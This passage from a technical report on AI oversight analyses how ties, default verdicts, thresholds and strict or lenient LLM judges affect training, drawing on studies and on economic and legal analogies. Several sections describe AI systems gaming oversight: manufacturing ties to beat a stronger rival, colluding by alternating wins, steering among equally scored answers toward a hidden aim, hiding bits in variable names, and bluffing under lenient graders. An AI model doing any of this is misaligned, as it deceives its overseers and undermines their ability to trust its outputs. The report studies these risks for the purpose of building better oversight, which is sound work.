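*d* = β ln[π(A) ÷ π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B) ÷ π₀(B)],

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. When raters prefer A, training increases *d*, with less force the larger *d* already is.

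Tied pairs can be used in this training in several ways. For each, the table gives the direction and relative strength of the push on *d*, first when the model has no preference and then when *d* = 2 in favour of A. The tie parameters are the same as before.

| How the tie enters training | Push at *d* = 0 | Push at *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 | 0 |
| As a win for A | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| As a win for B | −0.50 | −0.88 |
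| As half a win each | 0 | −0.38 |
| As a Rao–Kupper tie | 0 | −0.67 |
| As a Davidson tie | 0 | −0.23 |

The last three methods all pull the gap back to zero. At zero, the odds between the two answers are the same as before training, so a tie trains the model to keep its original preference between them, not to give both equally often.

Chen and colleagues measured the effects on translation and summarisation. For Chinese-to-English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, giving about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Plain DPO treated the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner.

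Adding tied pairs to plain DPO made the models worse at their tasks, though it kept them closer to the original model. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO, when trained with ties, performed about as well as plain DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the original model.

The researchers also used the reward gaps and the Rao–Kupper formulas to classify new pairs of translations as clear or tied. With β = 0.1, plain DPO trained only on clear pairs classified 87% of the clear pairs correctly but only 33% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version classified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties correctly. The model trained without ties usually assigned a strong preference between two translations of nearly equal quality, so leaving ties out of the training data does not keep a model neutral on such pairs.

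These ties are pairs that an automatic score, or in the summarisation task a trained model, found nearly equal. Their benefits may not carry over to cases where the overseer cannot tell which answer is better. Suppose an overseer calls a tie because it cannot follow either of two proofs, one of which is wrong. Training on that tie pulls the model back to its original odds between the right proof and the wrong one, undoing anything useful it learned from other pairs. Dropping the pair avoids this, so it is the better choice when the overseer is ignorant, unless the system can cause that ignorance on purpose. An explicit tie is better when the answers are known to be equally good.

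Liu and colleagues also found that a model that allows ties outperformed plain Bradley–Terry in fine-tuning. Open-source language models labelled the ties in that experiment because datasets with human-labelled ties were scarce. Neither study therefore shows what happens when a developer trains on ties labelled by human raters.

### What a tie means

Chatbot rating systems usually count a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. In the Elo system, borrowed from chess, a model rated 200 points above its rival has an expected score of 0.76. A tie scores only 0.5, so if the maximum adjustment is 32 points, the higher-rated model loses about 8 points to the other.

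Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested whether these adjustments make ratings more accurate. They used three collections of real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the largest with 106,000 votes on 55 models. In each collection, between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. For each comparison in turn, they predicted a win, loss or draw from the current ratings, then updated them. In a second version, they skipped the update after every draw.

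Skipping these updates improved predictions under all four rating systems tested, by between 0.5% and 3.0% on average. These gains are relative, so Elo's accuracy on one collection rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. The predictions still had to cover draws, and skipping the same number of updates at random did not help, so updating on draws seems to have made the ratings slightly worse.

The likely reason is that draws depend on the question. A language model scored 3,000 of the users' queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries that scored 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. Two models that both correctly name the capital of France will draw, however much they differ on harder questions. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly mattered. In the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps,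 draws were only 4% to 11% less likely.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a much stronger link between ties and closeness. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for pairs whose decisive votes split 60 to 40 or closer. The correlation between the tie rate and the winning margin was −0.575.

The two findings may be compatible. Lee measured how close two chatbots were by their results against each other, while Tang and colleagues used each chatbot's overall rating. Two chatbots with similar ratings may rarely tie if they are good at different things. This would also explain why Ameli and colleagues needed a tie parameter that varied between pairs. Easy queries could also account for part of Lee's pattern, because they make any two chatbots look alike.

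Lee also compared ways of counting ties when the aim is to find out which chatbot is better. Counting ties as half-votes instead of dropping them multiplies the winning margin by 1 − *t*, where *t* is the share of votes that are ties. For the closest tenth of pairs, the margin was at most 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped and 10.5 with half-votes. Either method needs about 235 votes in total to detect such a difference. Lee estimated 186 votes with ties dropped and 300 with half-votes, but the estimate does not account for a half-vote adding less noise than a win or loss, and the 186 votes exclude the ties a developer would have to collect along the way.

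The wording of the options matters too. Search Arena, where people compare chatbots that can search the web, lets users distinguish a tie from "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,103 of these comparisons. Users chose a tie in 20.5% of them and "both are bad" in another 11.4%, while GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, called a tie of either kind in only 4.25%. GPT-4.1 was prompted to call a tie when both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, probably a much narrower definition than most users had in mind.

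### Ties that the judge creates

A tie may also reflect the scale on which a judge reports its scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties, compared with 16% under the reference scores.

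Asking the judge to compare the answers directly removed most of these ties. Across 7,000 pairs, separate scoring produced ties 59.8% of the time, and direct comparison 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs that tied on separate scores, one answer had a higher reference score. When the judge compared these answers side by side, its verdicts were 78.5% accurate, ranging from 66% for small differences in quality to 94% for large ones.

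Comparing every pair among four answers takes six verdicts instead of four scores, and Landesberg found that direct comparison did not always help when choosing among four answers on a limited budget. But an overseer should still try it before treating equal scores as evidence that two answers are equally good.

Position bias also creates ties. Many LLM judges favour whichever answer comes first, so overseers often run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer then picks each answer once, which looks like a tie.

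Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found that position bias explains nearly all of one judge's ties. They collected four votes on each pair of answers, using two prompts and showing the answers in both orders. With the judge, a Qwen model, at temperature zero (which makes its verdicts nearly deterministic), the votes split two to two on 929 pairs, and in 905 of those the judge had picked whichever answer came first all four times.

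Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of two-to-two votes from 19.1% to 38.8%. The share of correct verdicts fell by 1.9 percentage points if the overseer abstained on ties and rose by 8.0 points if the overseer flipped a coin. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the 9.84-point gap between them was. That gap comes entirely from the tie rule, because flipping a coin turns half of the additional ties into correct verdicts. An overseer could easily mistake the effect of the tie rule for a change in the judge's ability.

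These ties increased by 36.8 points on questions where the judge had little overall preference between the right and wrong answers, but by only 0.7 points where it clearly favoured the right one. An answer's position mostly decides the vote when the judge has little other basis for choosing. A split vote is therefore a reasonable sign that a case is unsettled, but weak evidence that the two answers are equally good.

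Zhang and colleagues show how to separate a judge's preference from its position bias if coming first multiplies either answer's odds by the same factor. Suppose a judge favours answer A by 9 to 1 when A comes first, and is evenly split when A comes second. Its preference for A is then 3 to 1, and coming first triples an answer's odds. The two effects multiply to 9 to 1 when A comes first and cancel when A comes second. Estimating these odds takes many verdicts, not just one pair of votes on one question.

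### Who gains from a tie

The earlier condition for strategic ambiguity also applies to ties, with the chance of winning replacing the chance of being right. If a tie counts as half a win, every tie helps the weaker contestant and hurts the stronger one.

If the weaker contestant can make its own answer hard to compare, it can create ties without its rival's cooperation. Suppose a model would win 40 of 100 clear comparisons against a rival, but turns 30 of its 60 losses into ties. The table shows what an overseer would then estimate as the model's chance of winning a clear comparison.

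| Treatment of ties | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Loss for the model that caused the tie | 40.0% |
| Half a win each | 55.0% |
| Separate outcome, Rao–Kupper | 55.5% |
| Dropped | 57.1% |
| Separate outcome, Davidson | 57.1% |

Every method except the first ranks the weaker model above its rival. The tie models do no better than the cruder methods because they assume that a tie depends only on the two contestants' strengths and the judge's tendency to call ties. They cannot represent a contestant that causes ties when it is about to lose. The first method works only if the overseer knows who made the comparison unclear. If it cannot tell, penalising both sides would also punish the rival.

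Lowering the reward for a tie relative to a win has side effects, as happened in football. Leagues traditionally gave two points for a win and one for a draw. England raised a win to three points in 1981 to encourage attacking play, and most other leagues had followed by the mid-1990s.

Suppose the score is level near the end of a match. If a team attacks, it scores the winning goal with probability *g* and concedes one with probability *c*. Otherwise the match ends in a draw. Compared with settling for the draw, attacking gains *g* − *c* points on average under the old rule and 2*g* − *c* under the new one. Under the new rule, attacking is therefore worthwhile as long as the team is less than twice as likely to concede as to score. But a team already ahead loses two points instead of one if it concedes an equaliser, so it has more reason to defend.

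Garicano and Palacios-Huerta (2005), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied the change in Spain and found both effects. Teams used more attacking players, as the rule's supporters had hoped. They also committed more fouls and played more defensively when ahead, and the number of goals did not rise.

The three-point rule also makes the total payoff depend on the result. Two teams that meet twice earn two points each from two draws, but three each if they take turns winning. Two AI systems compared repeatedly under such a rule could gain by taking turns winning too. A lower payoff for ties could also encourage a system to make its answer stand out, for instance with a bolder tone, when the judge would otherwise find the two answers equal. An overseer that lowers the payoff should therefore check whether the additional decisive verdicts are correct.

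### Freedom among equal answers

When several answers share the top score, the reward does not determine which one the system gives. Pfau and Irving call this freedom a safety problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Tasks such as coding or research advice have many acceptable answers, and an AI system with a hidden aim could always choose the one that serves that aim. For example, if researchers asked which experiments to run first, the system could give sound advice but never mention a problem they had overlooked.

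The choice between tied answers can also carry hidden information. Choosing one of eight equally scored answers conveys three bits, so 100 such choices convey 300. In a program, variable names or comments might carry these bits without affecting whether the program works.

Coarse scores make this freedom more dangerous. In Landesberg's example, four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all receive the same top score. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.74. A system biased toward the worst answer can deliver 0.68 every time without losing any reward.

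A more discriminating judge would remove some of this freedom. A commenter on Pfau and Irving's post argues that, in the example of the overlooked problem, advice that mentions the problem should win a direct comparison if the overseer can recognise that the problem matters. The remaining freedom concerns differences the overseer cannot see or does not care about.

For these cases, Pfau and Irving propose making the choice random. Drawing lots among the system's suggestions is not enough, because the system may have slanted all of them the same way. So they describe a game between two AI players, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a test that labels some answers "evil", and Alice then answers the question. Alice wins if the test does not flag her answer. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similar answer that scores as well and passes the test. Alice does badly if she always favours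 one kind of answer, because Bob can learn to flag it.

With unlimited computing power, Alice's best strategy is to choose uniformly among the high-scoring answers. If every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, at least half her answers will be good. The commenter objects that giving bad answers half the time is still far too often. The reply is that randomness makes it hard for Alice to pursue the same hidden aim across many tasks, which may be enough when no single answer can do great harm. It would not be enough when one bad answer could cause a catastrophe. Pfau and Irving leave open whether the game works with realistic limits on computing power, and report no experiments.

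The commenter would rather penalise the system for departing from what a capable human would have written. Training on explicit ties similarly pulls the odds between equally good answers back to those of the original model. This prevents training from introducing a new slant among the tied answers, but it also preserves any slant the original model had.

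## Default verdicts and the burden of proof

An overseer that can neither abstain nor call a tie usually gives every unsettled case the same verdict. A lenient overseer accepts any answer it cannot fault, so unsettled answers earn full credit (*u* = 1), while a strict one rejects any answer it cannot confirm, so they earn none (*u* = 0). Some benchmarks explicitly adopt the lenient default by counting an answer as correct unless someone refutes it, and a debate protocol can do much the same by favouring one player when nobody finds a flaw.

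Most overseers have an unannounced default verdict, because any threshold creates one. An LLM judge can report the probability that an answer is right, and the developer decides how high that probability must be for the answer to pass. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) describes a judge that gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital for the Roman Republic. The answer failed because the threshold was 98%. With the threshold at 50%, the same judge accepted 49% of one model's wrong answers.

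### Leniency varies with the judge

Two judges can be equally accurate and still have opposite defaults. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded the same 600 responses to very hard questions. The judges saw the correct answer, so they only had to decide whether the response matched it, and on average they were right 96.5% of the time.

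All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers. Fewer than 90% agreed on 47 answers, which the researchers call ambiguous and settled by hand. The table shows how often changing only one feature of the judge changed a verdict, and the average difference in leniency (the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts) on the ambiguous answers.

| What changed | Verdicts changed, all answers | Verdicts changed, ambiguous answers | Difference in leniency, ambiguous answers |
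|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.1% | 36.5% | 15.7 points |
| Prompt detail | 2.5% | 17.5% | 5.6 points |
| Reasoning effort | 2.0% | 13.5% | 0.8 points |

The choice of model therefore matters most when the verdict is doubtful. On another 124 answers, where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, the errors of three OpenAI models were all false rejects, while those of Gemini 3.7 Flash were all false accepts. The prompt also affected the balance of errors. Across all the answers, false accepts made up 81.3% of errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one.

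These percentages are based on few errors, about 21 per judge on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. Even so, a developer who replaces one judge with another of equal accuracy may change the default without noticing.

### False accepts and false rejects

The two kinds of error have a simple combined effect on training. Let *x* be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and *y* the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then scores 1 − *y* on average and a wrong one scores *x*, so the gap between them is

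*J* = 1 − *x* − *y*.

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so only this gap affects what the model learns. If *J* is 0.5, right answers gain on wrong ones half as fast as with a perfect checker, though dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing about correctness, and if it is negative, training favors wrong answers. The coin flip for unsettled answers was a special case in which both error rates were equal.

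Gupta and Joshi's survey collects error rates for many checkers. Rules that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while LLM judges and unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong ones. The rows below come from different studies using different data, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
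| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| LLM verifier, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak LLM judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |

The same arithmetic shows what a default does. Suppose again that the overseer settles right answers with probability *s*ᴿ and wrong ones with probability *s*ᵂ, and gives *u* to the rest. A right answer scores *s*ᴿ + (1 − *s*ᴿ)*u* on average and a wrong one (1 − *s*ᵂ)*u*. The gap is

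*s*ᴿ + *u*(*s*ᵂ − *s*ᴿ).

The gap equals *s*ᴿ, the chance of confirming a right answer, if the default is strict, and *s*ᵂ, the chance of catching a wrong answer, if it is lenient. The next table applies this to three imaginary overseers.

| Overseer | *s*ᴿ | *s*ᵂ | Gap, strict default | Gap, half credit | Gap, lenient default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that can only find bugs | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
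| Proof assistant that can only confirm | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Human reader who can do either | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The graded system can change the chances of settlement. If it couldn't, the overseer should pick a lenient default when it is better at catching errors and a strict one when it is better at confirming right answers. Under a lenient default, a system with a wrong answer gains by making the error harder to catch, which lowers *s*ᵂ and weakens the signal the overseer relies on. Under a strict default, a system with a right answer gains by making it easier to confirm, which raises *s*ᴿ. This is an advantage of strictness that the gap in the table doesn't include.

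*J* also predicts training poorly when errors are not random. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 76% on a mathematics test when the checker was always right, and still scored 72% when the checker reversed its verdict on 40% of the questions. Yet a Llama model collapsed when the checker reversed 30%, although *J* was higher. In another experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers because they contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

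Models also adapt to false rejects. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that switched to Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Such false rejects do little harm as long as the model can work around them.

An overseer with a strict default can also estimate how often it rejects correct answers and adjust for that. In one study, a rule-based checker rejected correct answers because of their format. A small verifier model rechecked about 10% of the rejections to estimate how many were wrong, and correcting for these errors raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The same correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes.

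### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981, economists worked out the case for a strict default using models where a seller knows more than a buyer. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie.

Suppose buyers assume that an unlabelled box holds 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 will then label the box, so the unlabelled ones will hold about 25 on average. Once buyers realise this, sellers with more than 25 will label theirs too. The process ends when buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty, which gives every seller with any apples a reason to state the number. The credit for unclear answers unravelled in the same way in the simple model of blurring.

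Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. A salesperson has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesperson reports, the salesperson reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

The proof is short. The salesperson can always show all the data, so they never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. But a rational buyer's estimates are right on average. If they are never too low, they can never be too high, so they always equal the estimate from the full data.

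The result depends heavily on the requirement that the buyer respond sensibly. Without it, there is another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesperson reveals nothing. An overseer that rejects good evidence along with bad would create the same situation.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesperson shows the *k* most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of these. An overseer who can read only part of the evidence should likewise expect to see the most favourable part, and assume the rest is no better than the worst item shown.

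Full disclosure depends on evidence that is easy to show and verify, such as a diamond's weight. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor whose contribution to the study of ulcers would take years of medical training to explain. The doctor could quickly claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but no one could verify it. In such cases, Grossman proposes a warranty against something that anyone can observe. A car maker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Similarly, an overseer could withhold part of a reward until there has been time to discover errors.

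### When silence may be innocent

Milgrom's buyer can also tell when the salesperson is hiding something. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers stay silent about information whose release would not affect their firms' earnings. In Dye's model, they do so because a manager may have no information to release, and investors cannot distinguish this manager from one who is hiding bad news.

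The apples show how much this matters. Let each number of apples be equally likely, and suppose that with probability *q* the seller has no idea how many there are. If buyers value an unlabelled box correctly, they will treat it as holding

100√*q* ÷ (1 + √*q*)

apples, and every informed seller with fewer than that will say nothing.

| Chance that the seller doesn't know | Value of an unlabelled box | Informed sellers who stay silent |
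|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 apples | none |
| 1% | 9 apples | 9% |
| 4% | 17 apples | 17% |
| 25% | 33 apples | 33% |

In the last row, half of the silent sellers know nothing and have 50 apples on average. The other half know they have fewer than 33 and average about 17. Together they average 33, so the buyers' belief is correct. Even a 1% chance that a seller knows nothing lets the 9% of informed sellers with the fewest apples hide by staying silent.

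A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If certifying the number costs as much as 10 apples, sellers with fewer than 20 do better by staying silent, and an unlabelled box is worth 10 on average. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) analyses both obstacles in a stock market, and managers in its model also disclose only news that is good enough.

Language models are often in the position of Dye's uninformed manager. A model may remember a fact correctly but be unable to prove it, or it may have a sound proof that is too long for the overseer to read. An overseer that gives every unproved answer a zero treats these cases as if the model were hiding something, but giving unproved answers any credit also encourages bluffing.

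### Deterrence and chilling

Courts face this choice when they set a burden of proof. A civil court in the United States normally finds a defendant liable if the claim is more likely than not true, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A separate rule, the burden of production, determines how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. In each case the defendant wins if the other side's evidence falls short, so the default verdict is lenient.

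Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that lawyers have given surprisingly little justification for these thresholds. He argues that the right threshold depends on how it changes people's behaviour. Requiring less evidence deters more people from harmful acts, because they expect punishment more often. It also discourages harmless or useful acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones. Doctors, for instance, may avoid high-risk patients because they fear a mistaken finding of malpractice.

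The size of each effect depends on how many people are close to indifferent between acting and not acting. If the harm is mild and nearly impossible to deter, and much useful activity is at risk, a court should demand very strong evidence. If the harm is extreme and easy to deter, and little useful activity would suffer, weak evidence should be enough. No fixed probability threshold, such as 50% or 95%, can be right for both cases.

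Demanding more evidence can increase the number of innocent people a court punishes. Suppose 1,000 innocent people come before the court each year and it punishes 10% of them, or 100. A stricter standard lowers the error rate to 6%, but it also makes the activity that brought them to court less risky. More people then engage in it, so 2,000 innocent people come before the court and it punishes 120. This need not happen, but Kaplow considers it plausible in some settings. A stricter standard also deters less crime, so there are more investigations, and each one may catch the wrong person.

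A strict default for AI answers discourages good work in the same way, as happened with the long proof that scored less than a short, probably wrong answer. The damage depends on how many good answers are near the cutoff. If nearly every right answer can easily be backed with evidence, a strict default will discourage very little good work.

Kaplow treats decisions about the future separately. A regulator deciding whether to approve a drug does not need to influence past conduct, so it can weigh the likely benefits against the likely harms, as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. An AI overseer makes both kinds of decision. Deciding whether to use an existing answer is like approving a drug, while choosing a reward for it in training is more like setting a legal standard, because the reward affects later answers. So an overseer can reasonably refuse to use an unconfirmed proof and still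 give the model some reward for it. Kaplow (2011) formalizes the theory in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* and finds that the best threshold also depends on whether cases come from monitoring, investigations or audits.

### Scotland's third verdict

Scottish juries used to have a third verdict, "not proven", for cases between guilty and not guilty. It was legally equivalent to not guilty, because both acquitted the accused. According to Scottish Business News' *Scotland's not proven verdict scrapped in landmark justice reform*, critics complained that it confused juries and denied victims a sense of closure.

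The *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025*, which received Royal Assent in October 2025, removed Scotland's verdict for doubtful cases and strengthened the default of acquittal. According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025), juries in new trials from 1 January 2026 can no longer return "not proven", and a conviction requires at least two thirds of the 15 jurors instead of a simple majority. A nine-to-six vote for guilt is therefore no longer enough to convict.

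It is too early to know what difference this makes. Just before the change, the Law Society of Scotland's *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025) expressed significant concerns about removing the verdict. In June 2026, the WS Society's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2026) noted that nobody had yet fully assessed the practical effects. The reforms also allow more detailed research into jury deliberations, which may eventually help to separate the effect of removing the verdict from that of requiring a larger majority.

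In this report's terms, "not proven" separated the verdict from the payoff. The accused received the same outcome as someone found not guilty, but the record showed that the jury had doubts. An AI overseer can do this more easily than a court can, because training uses only the score and the label carries no stigma. The overseer can give "refuted" and "not confirmed" the same reward but record them separately, so the developer can later audit the unconfirmed answers.

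### What a strict judge teaches

Yue and Vance tested what language models learn from graders with different thresholds. They did 814 training runs with two models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The models had to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run trained a model on 750 questions and then tested it on new ones.

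The graders included an answer key, several LLM judges without the key, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand. For each LLM judge, the researchers raised the threshold for accepting an answer from 50% until the judge accepted a chosen share of the untrained model's answers. At the strictest setting, that share was about 35%. About 83% of Llama's answers to PopQA, one of the three question sets, were correct before training, so a judge that accepted only 35% of them had to reject more than half of the correct answers.

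The damage was uneven. A separate test covered the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones. The table shows the results for Llama with a Qwen judge. The last two columns cover only capitals that Llama knew before training.

| Judge's threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | *J* | New questions refused | Former capitals refused | Present-day capitals refused |
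|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49% | 13% | 0.38 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 26% | 0.56 | 26% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.94 | 6% | 42% | 0.52 | 48% | 88% | 0% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 56% | 0.42 | 61% | 98% | 1% |

At the strictest threshold, Llama almost completely stopped naming the capitals of former states, though it had known 187 of them. The problem already appears at 0.80, where the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does and *J* is highest. The 42% at that threshold is an average of five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%, so a developer who did only one run might miss the problem.

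A model trained with a very lenient judge, set to the lowest threshold, never learned to abstain. Averaged over the question sets, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after this training, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

### Twelve verdicts

The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the strictest threshold, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. To test whether these few verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections at its strictest setting and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. They trained each model twice in each condition.

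| Of the 12 right answers, the grader rejects | Llama refuses former capitals | Qwen refuses former capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

With a copy of the Qwen judge's rejections at the 0.80 threshold, the same change raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Llama refused only 6% to 8% of new questions overall in those runs, and twelve verdicts out of 750 hardly affect a checker's average error rates, so neither the overall refusal rate nor *J* would have revealed the problem.

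The models could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the former capitals it had refused to name after training with the strict Qwen judge. Che and colleagues found much the same in models that had stopped answering altogether. In the capitals experiment, the refusals were limited to one kind of question, which makes them harder to notice.

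The trained models also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones.

Part of the loss came from strictness alone. The researchers used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, until the model abstained as often as it did under the strict judges. Llama then refused 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%. At the 0.80 threshold, equally strict random rejections removed only 4% to 5%. The rest of the loss depended on which answers the judge rejected.

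### Why false rejects spread further

On the training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The model had memorised particular wrong answers, which were of no use on other questions.

A false reject is more likely to stem from the question than from the particular answer. A judge unsure about the capitals of former states will doubt nearly any answer about them, so the model can learn to avoid the whole subject. Yue and Vance measured a correlation of 0.53 between the strictest judges' verdicts on different right answers to the same question, compared with 0.22 for wrong answers.

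False accepts can still do harm, because if a judge rewards a form of answer, the model can use that form on any question. In all eight runs with a grader that rewarded long wrong answers, long answers spread to new questions. The checker that accepted answers because of the word "python" had the same weakness.

An answer key can also produce false rejects. On one set of questions, the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording differed from the reference. After training, Llama refused 70% of new questions and performed slightly worse than before. In four of the six Qwen runs, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

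A panel of judges did not help. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote and made the panel as strict as a single strict judge. The panel distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the 12 crucial answers. The judges came from different companies but tended to reject the same answers. After training with this panel, Qwen refused 85% of the former capitals and Llama 95%. With a looser threshold, the panel would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but Yue and Vance did not train a model with that version.

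They advise developers to count a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the model will probably stop answering that kind. After training, developers should also count the model's refusals by kind of question.

### The model's own vote

Yue and Vance also tried a grader that made no judgments. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". This is also a strict default, but it applies when too few of the model's answers agree instead of when a judge is unsure.

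The models trained this way scored an average of 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key across six combinations of model and question set, on a scale where answering everything correctly scores 100. The 95% interval ran from 1.1 points below to 0.7 above. Qwen refused 9% of the former-capital questions it could answer, and Llama refused 11%. Under the strict Qwen judge, those rates were 82% and 98%.

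The vote did well as a grader partly because training with better graders helped the models so little on new questions. Even training with the answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred than training with the vote. The models mostly learned to recognise their own uncertainty without taking 32 samples.

However, the method needs a suitable cut-off. Qwen was overconfident on one question set, where its answers were right only half the time even when 29 of 32 agreed. With the cut-off at 20, it learned to answer too often and scored 3.4 points below the key. Raising the cut-off to 27 fixed this, but choosing the cut-off requires some labelled examples.

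None of the 18 runs with the standard cut-off collapsed, but they lasted only 120 steps and used fixed votes from the original model. Gupta and Joshi report that training on a model's own signals eventually collapses in long runs, typically by about 1,000 steps. In one such run, where the answer key was the majority vote of the model being trained, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

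All these results concern short factual answers and fairly small models. Yue and Vance did not establish whether whole categories disappear in the same way from longer writing. One attempt with a different refusal task left this unresolved because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

### Pessimistic reward models

A default can also be gradual, so that doubt lowers an answer's score without automatically failing it. A developer can train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score one answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The first has the higher average (0.60 against 0.55), but a developer who uses the lowest score prefers the second (0.5 against 0.1).

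Researchers proposed such ensembles in 2023 and 2024 to stop models from exploiting the mistakes of a single reward model. According to Yue and Vance's summary of that work, ensembles reduced the problem but did not remove it, partly because the reward models made the same errors. If all three wrongly score an answer 0.9, the lowest score is still 0.9.

A pessimistic score also penalises good answers that are unfamiliar to the reward models, so it can discourage honest work much as a strict threshold does. In GRPO, a penalty that is the same for every answer in a group has no effect. But if the model can also say "I don't know" for a fixed 0.5, a penalty on every real answer gives it more reason to refuse. If the penalty lowered an answer's score from 0.6 to 0.45, the model would learn to refuse even though the reward models rated the answer as better than a refusal. Yue and Vance's judges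 gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so their runs don't show whether a gradual penalty would make a model stop answering a whole kind of question.

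## Debates and critiques that end without a winner

The arguments in a debate do not always settle the question, but under the simplest rules the judge must still name a winner. The paper *AI safety via debate*, which proposed these rules, also suggests a way for a debater to win by showing that the question is too hard to answer.

### Winning by admitting ignorance

Under the proposal, the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. If admitting ignorance were enough, a debater could win any debate by saying that nobody knows. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and Alice argues that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob must find an advantage of Bali that, in the judge's view, no advantage of Alaska offsets.

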